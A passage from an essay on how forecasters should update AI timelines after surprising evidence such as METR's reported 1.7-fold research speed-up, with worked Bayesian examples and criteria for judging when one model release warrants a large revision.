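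The November move was the largest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Even in the project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

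Such a surprising result should move a forecast a long way, but less if the measurement is unreliable. Suppose the forecaster had given a 15% chance that the old model badly underestimated AI's help, and that a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 60% chance if it did and a 4% chance if it didn't. If METR's estimate is certainly right, the 15% rises to 73%. But if METR had a 20% chance of reporting such a figure even without such a speed-up, the 15% rises only to 34%. (These probabilities are invented, except for the 4%.) METR's own range was wide, and outsiders can't see most of its evidence for AI's share.

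Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast from the new figure by keeping only the simulated futures in their model that matched it. This applies Bayes' rule directly, but it leaves only a small group of extreme simulations, where nobody has tested the model. They also ran several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. Some of these rely on Anthropic's own reports about productivity and automation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

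Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly. METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this may come soon, but doubt that it would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because other fields lack the necessary data. The findings give them no evidence about the step they doubt. Suppose someone's probability of automated AI research in 2027 rises from 20% to 70%, while their probability that broad superhuman ability would then follow by the end of the year stays at 20%. Their probability of both rises from 4% to 14%, still well below the project's range.

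The direction of the November update therefore fits the rule, and so does its premise that the result was a large surprise. The forecast for automated AI research has better support than the forecast for all white-collar work.

### When one release deserves a large move

Waiting for several releases can leave a forecast out of date. A forecaster who spent a year confirming that reasoning models had raised the pace would have used the slower trend for that whole year. The argument against waiting is that a rare release justifies a large move at once, because it reveals a new method or refutes a claimed limit.

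The likelihood rule can move a forecast a long way after one release. If the new model in the example had gained 18 points instead of 10, the probability of the fastest view would have jumped from 25% to 91%. However, that calculation leaves out one-time gains, such as those from an unusually large pretraining run. If we add to every view a 10% chance that a release includes an extra 10-point jump, the same result raises the fastest view's probability only to 67%, which is still a very large move for one release.

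If a claimed limit implies that no language model will ever do a certain task, one genuine success reduces the probability that the limit is real to zero. How much this changes a timeline depends on how much the forecast relied on the limit. Suppose a forecaster gave the limit a 40% chance of being real, and gave a milestone a 10% chance by 2030 if it was and a 40% chance if it wasn't. Their overall estimate was 28%, and the success raises it to 40%.

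In December 2025 Kokotajlo described the past decade of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". Wiblin gives the recent example of continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. In October 2025 many people thought AI agents would stay unreliable until someone solved it, and Andrej Karpathy expected useful agents to take another decade. Two months later, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Karpathy was describing an upheaval in the programming profession, although Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning in those two months. People who had thought useful programming agents required continual learning had good reason to change their minds at once. Other work could still require it, and Kokotajlo counts it among the more plausible remaining limits.

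A few checks can help readers recognise such a release. Someone should have said beforehand that the task was out of reach, and for a reason that applies to the method in general. The Riemann proof met the first half of that test. The new model should also stay ahead when testers give older models the same harness and similar compute. If a new training method produced the advance, developers should still have room to scale that method up. A similar jump at a competitor that adopts the method is the best confirmation, though it comes later.

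An advance deserves more weight if the developer didn't train for it directly. Wiblin was unsure what to make of a mathematical discovery that OpenAI announced in May, because developers train models heavily on mathematics and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute its attempts used. He would have updated more on sudden insights that reframed a whole problem, since training doesn't directly reward them. He would also make a large update if AI managers could run a profitable business against human competitors. When he recorded the episode in July, AI managers were running a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and both were losing money.
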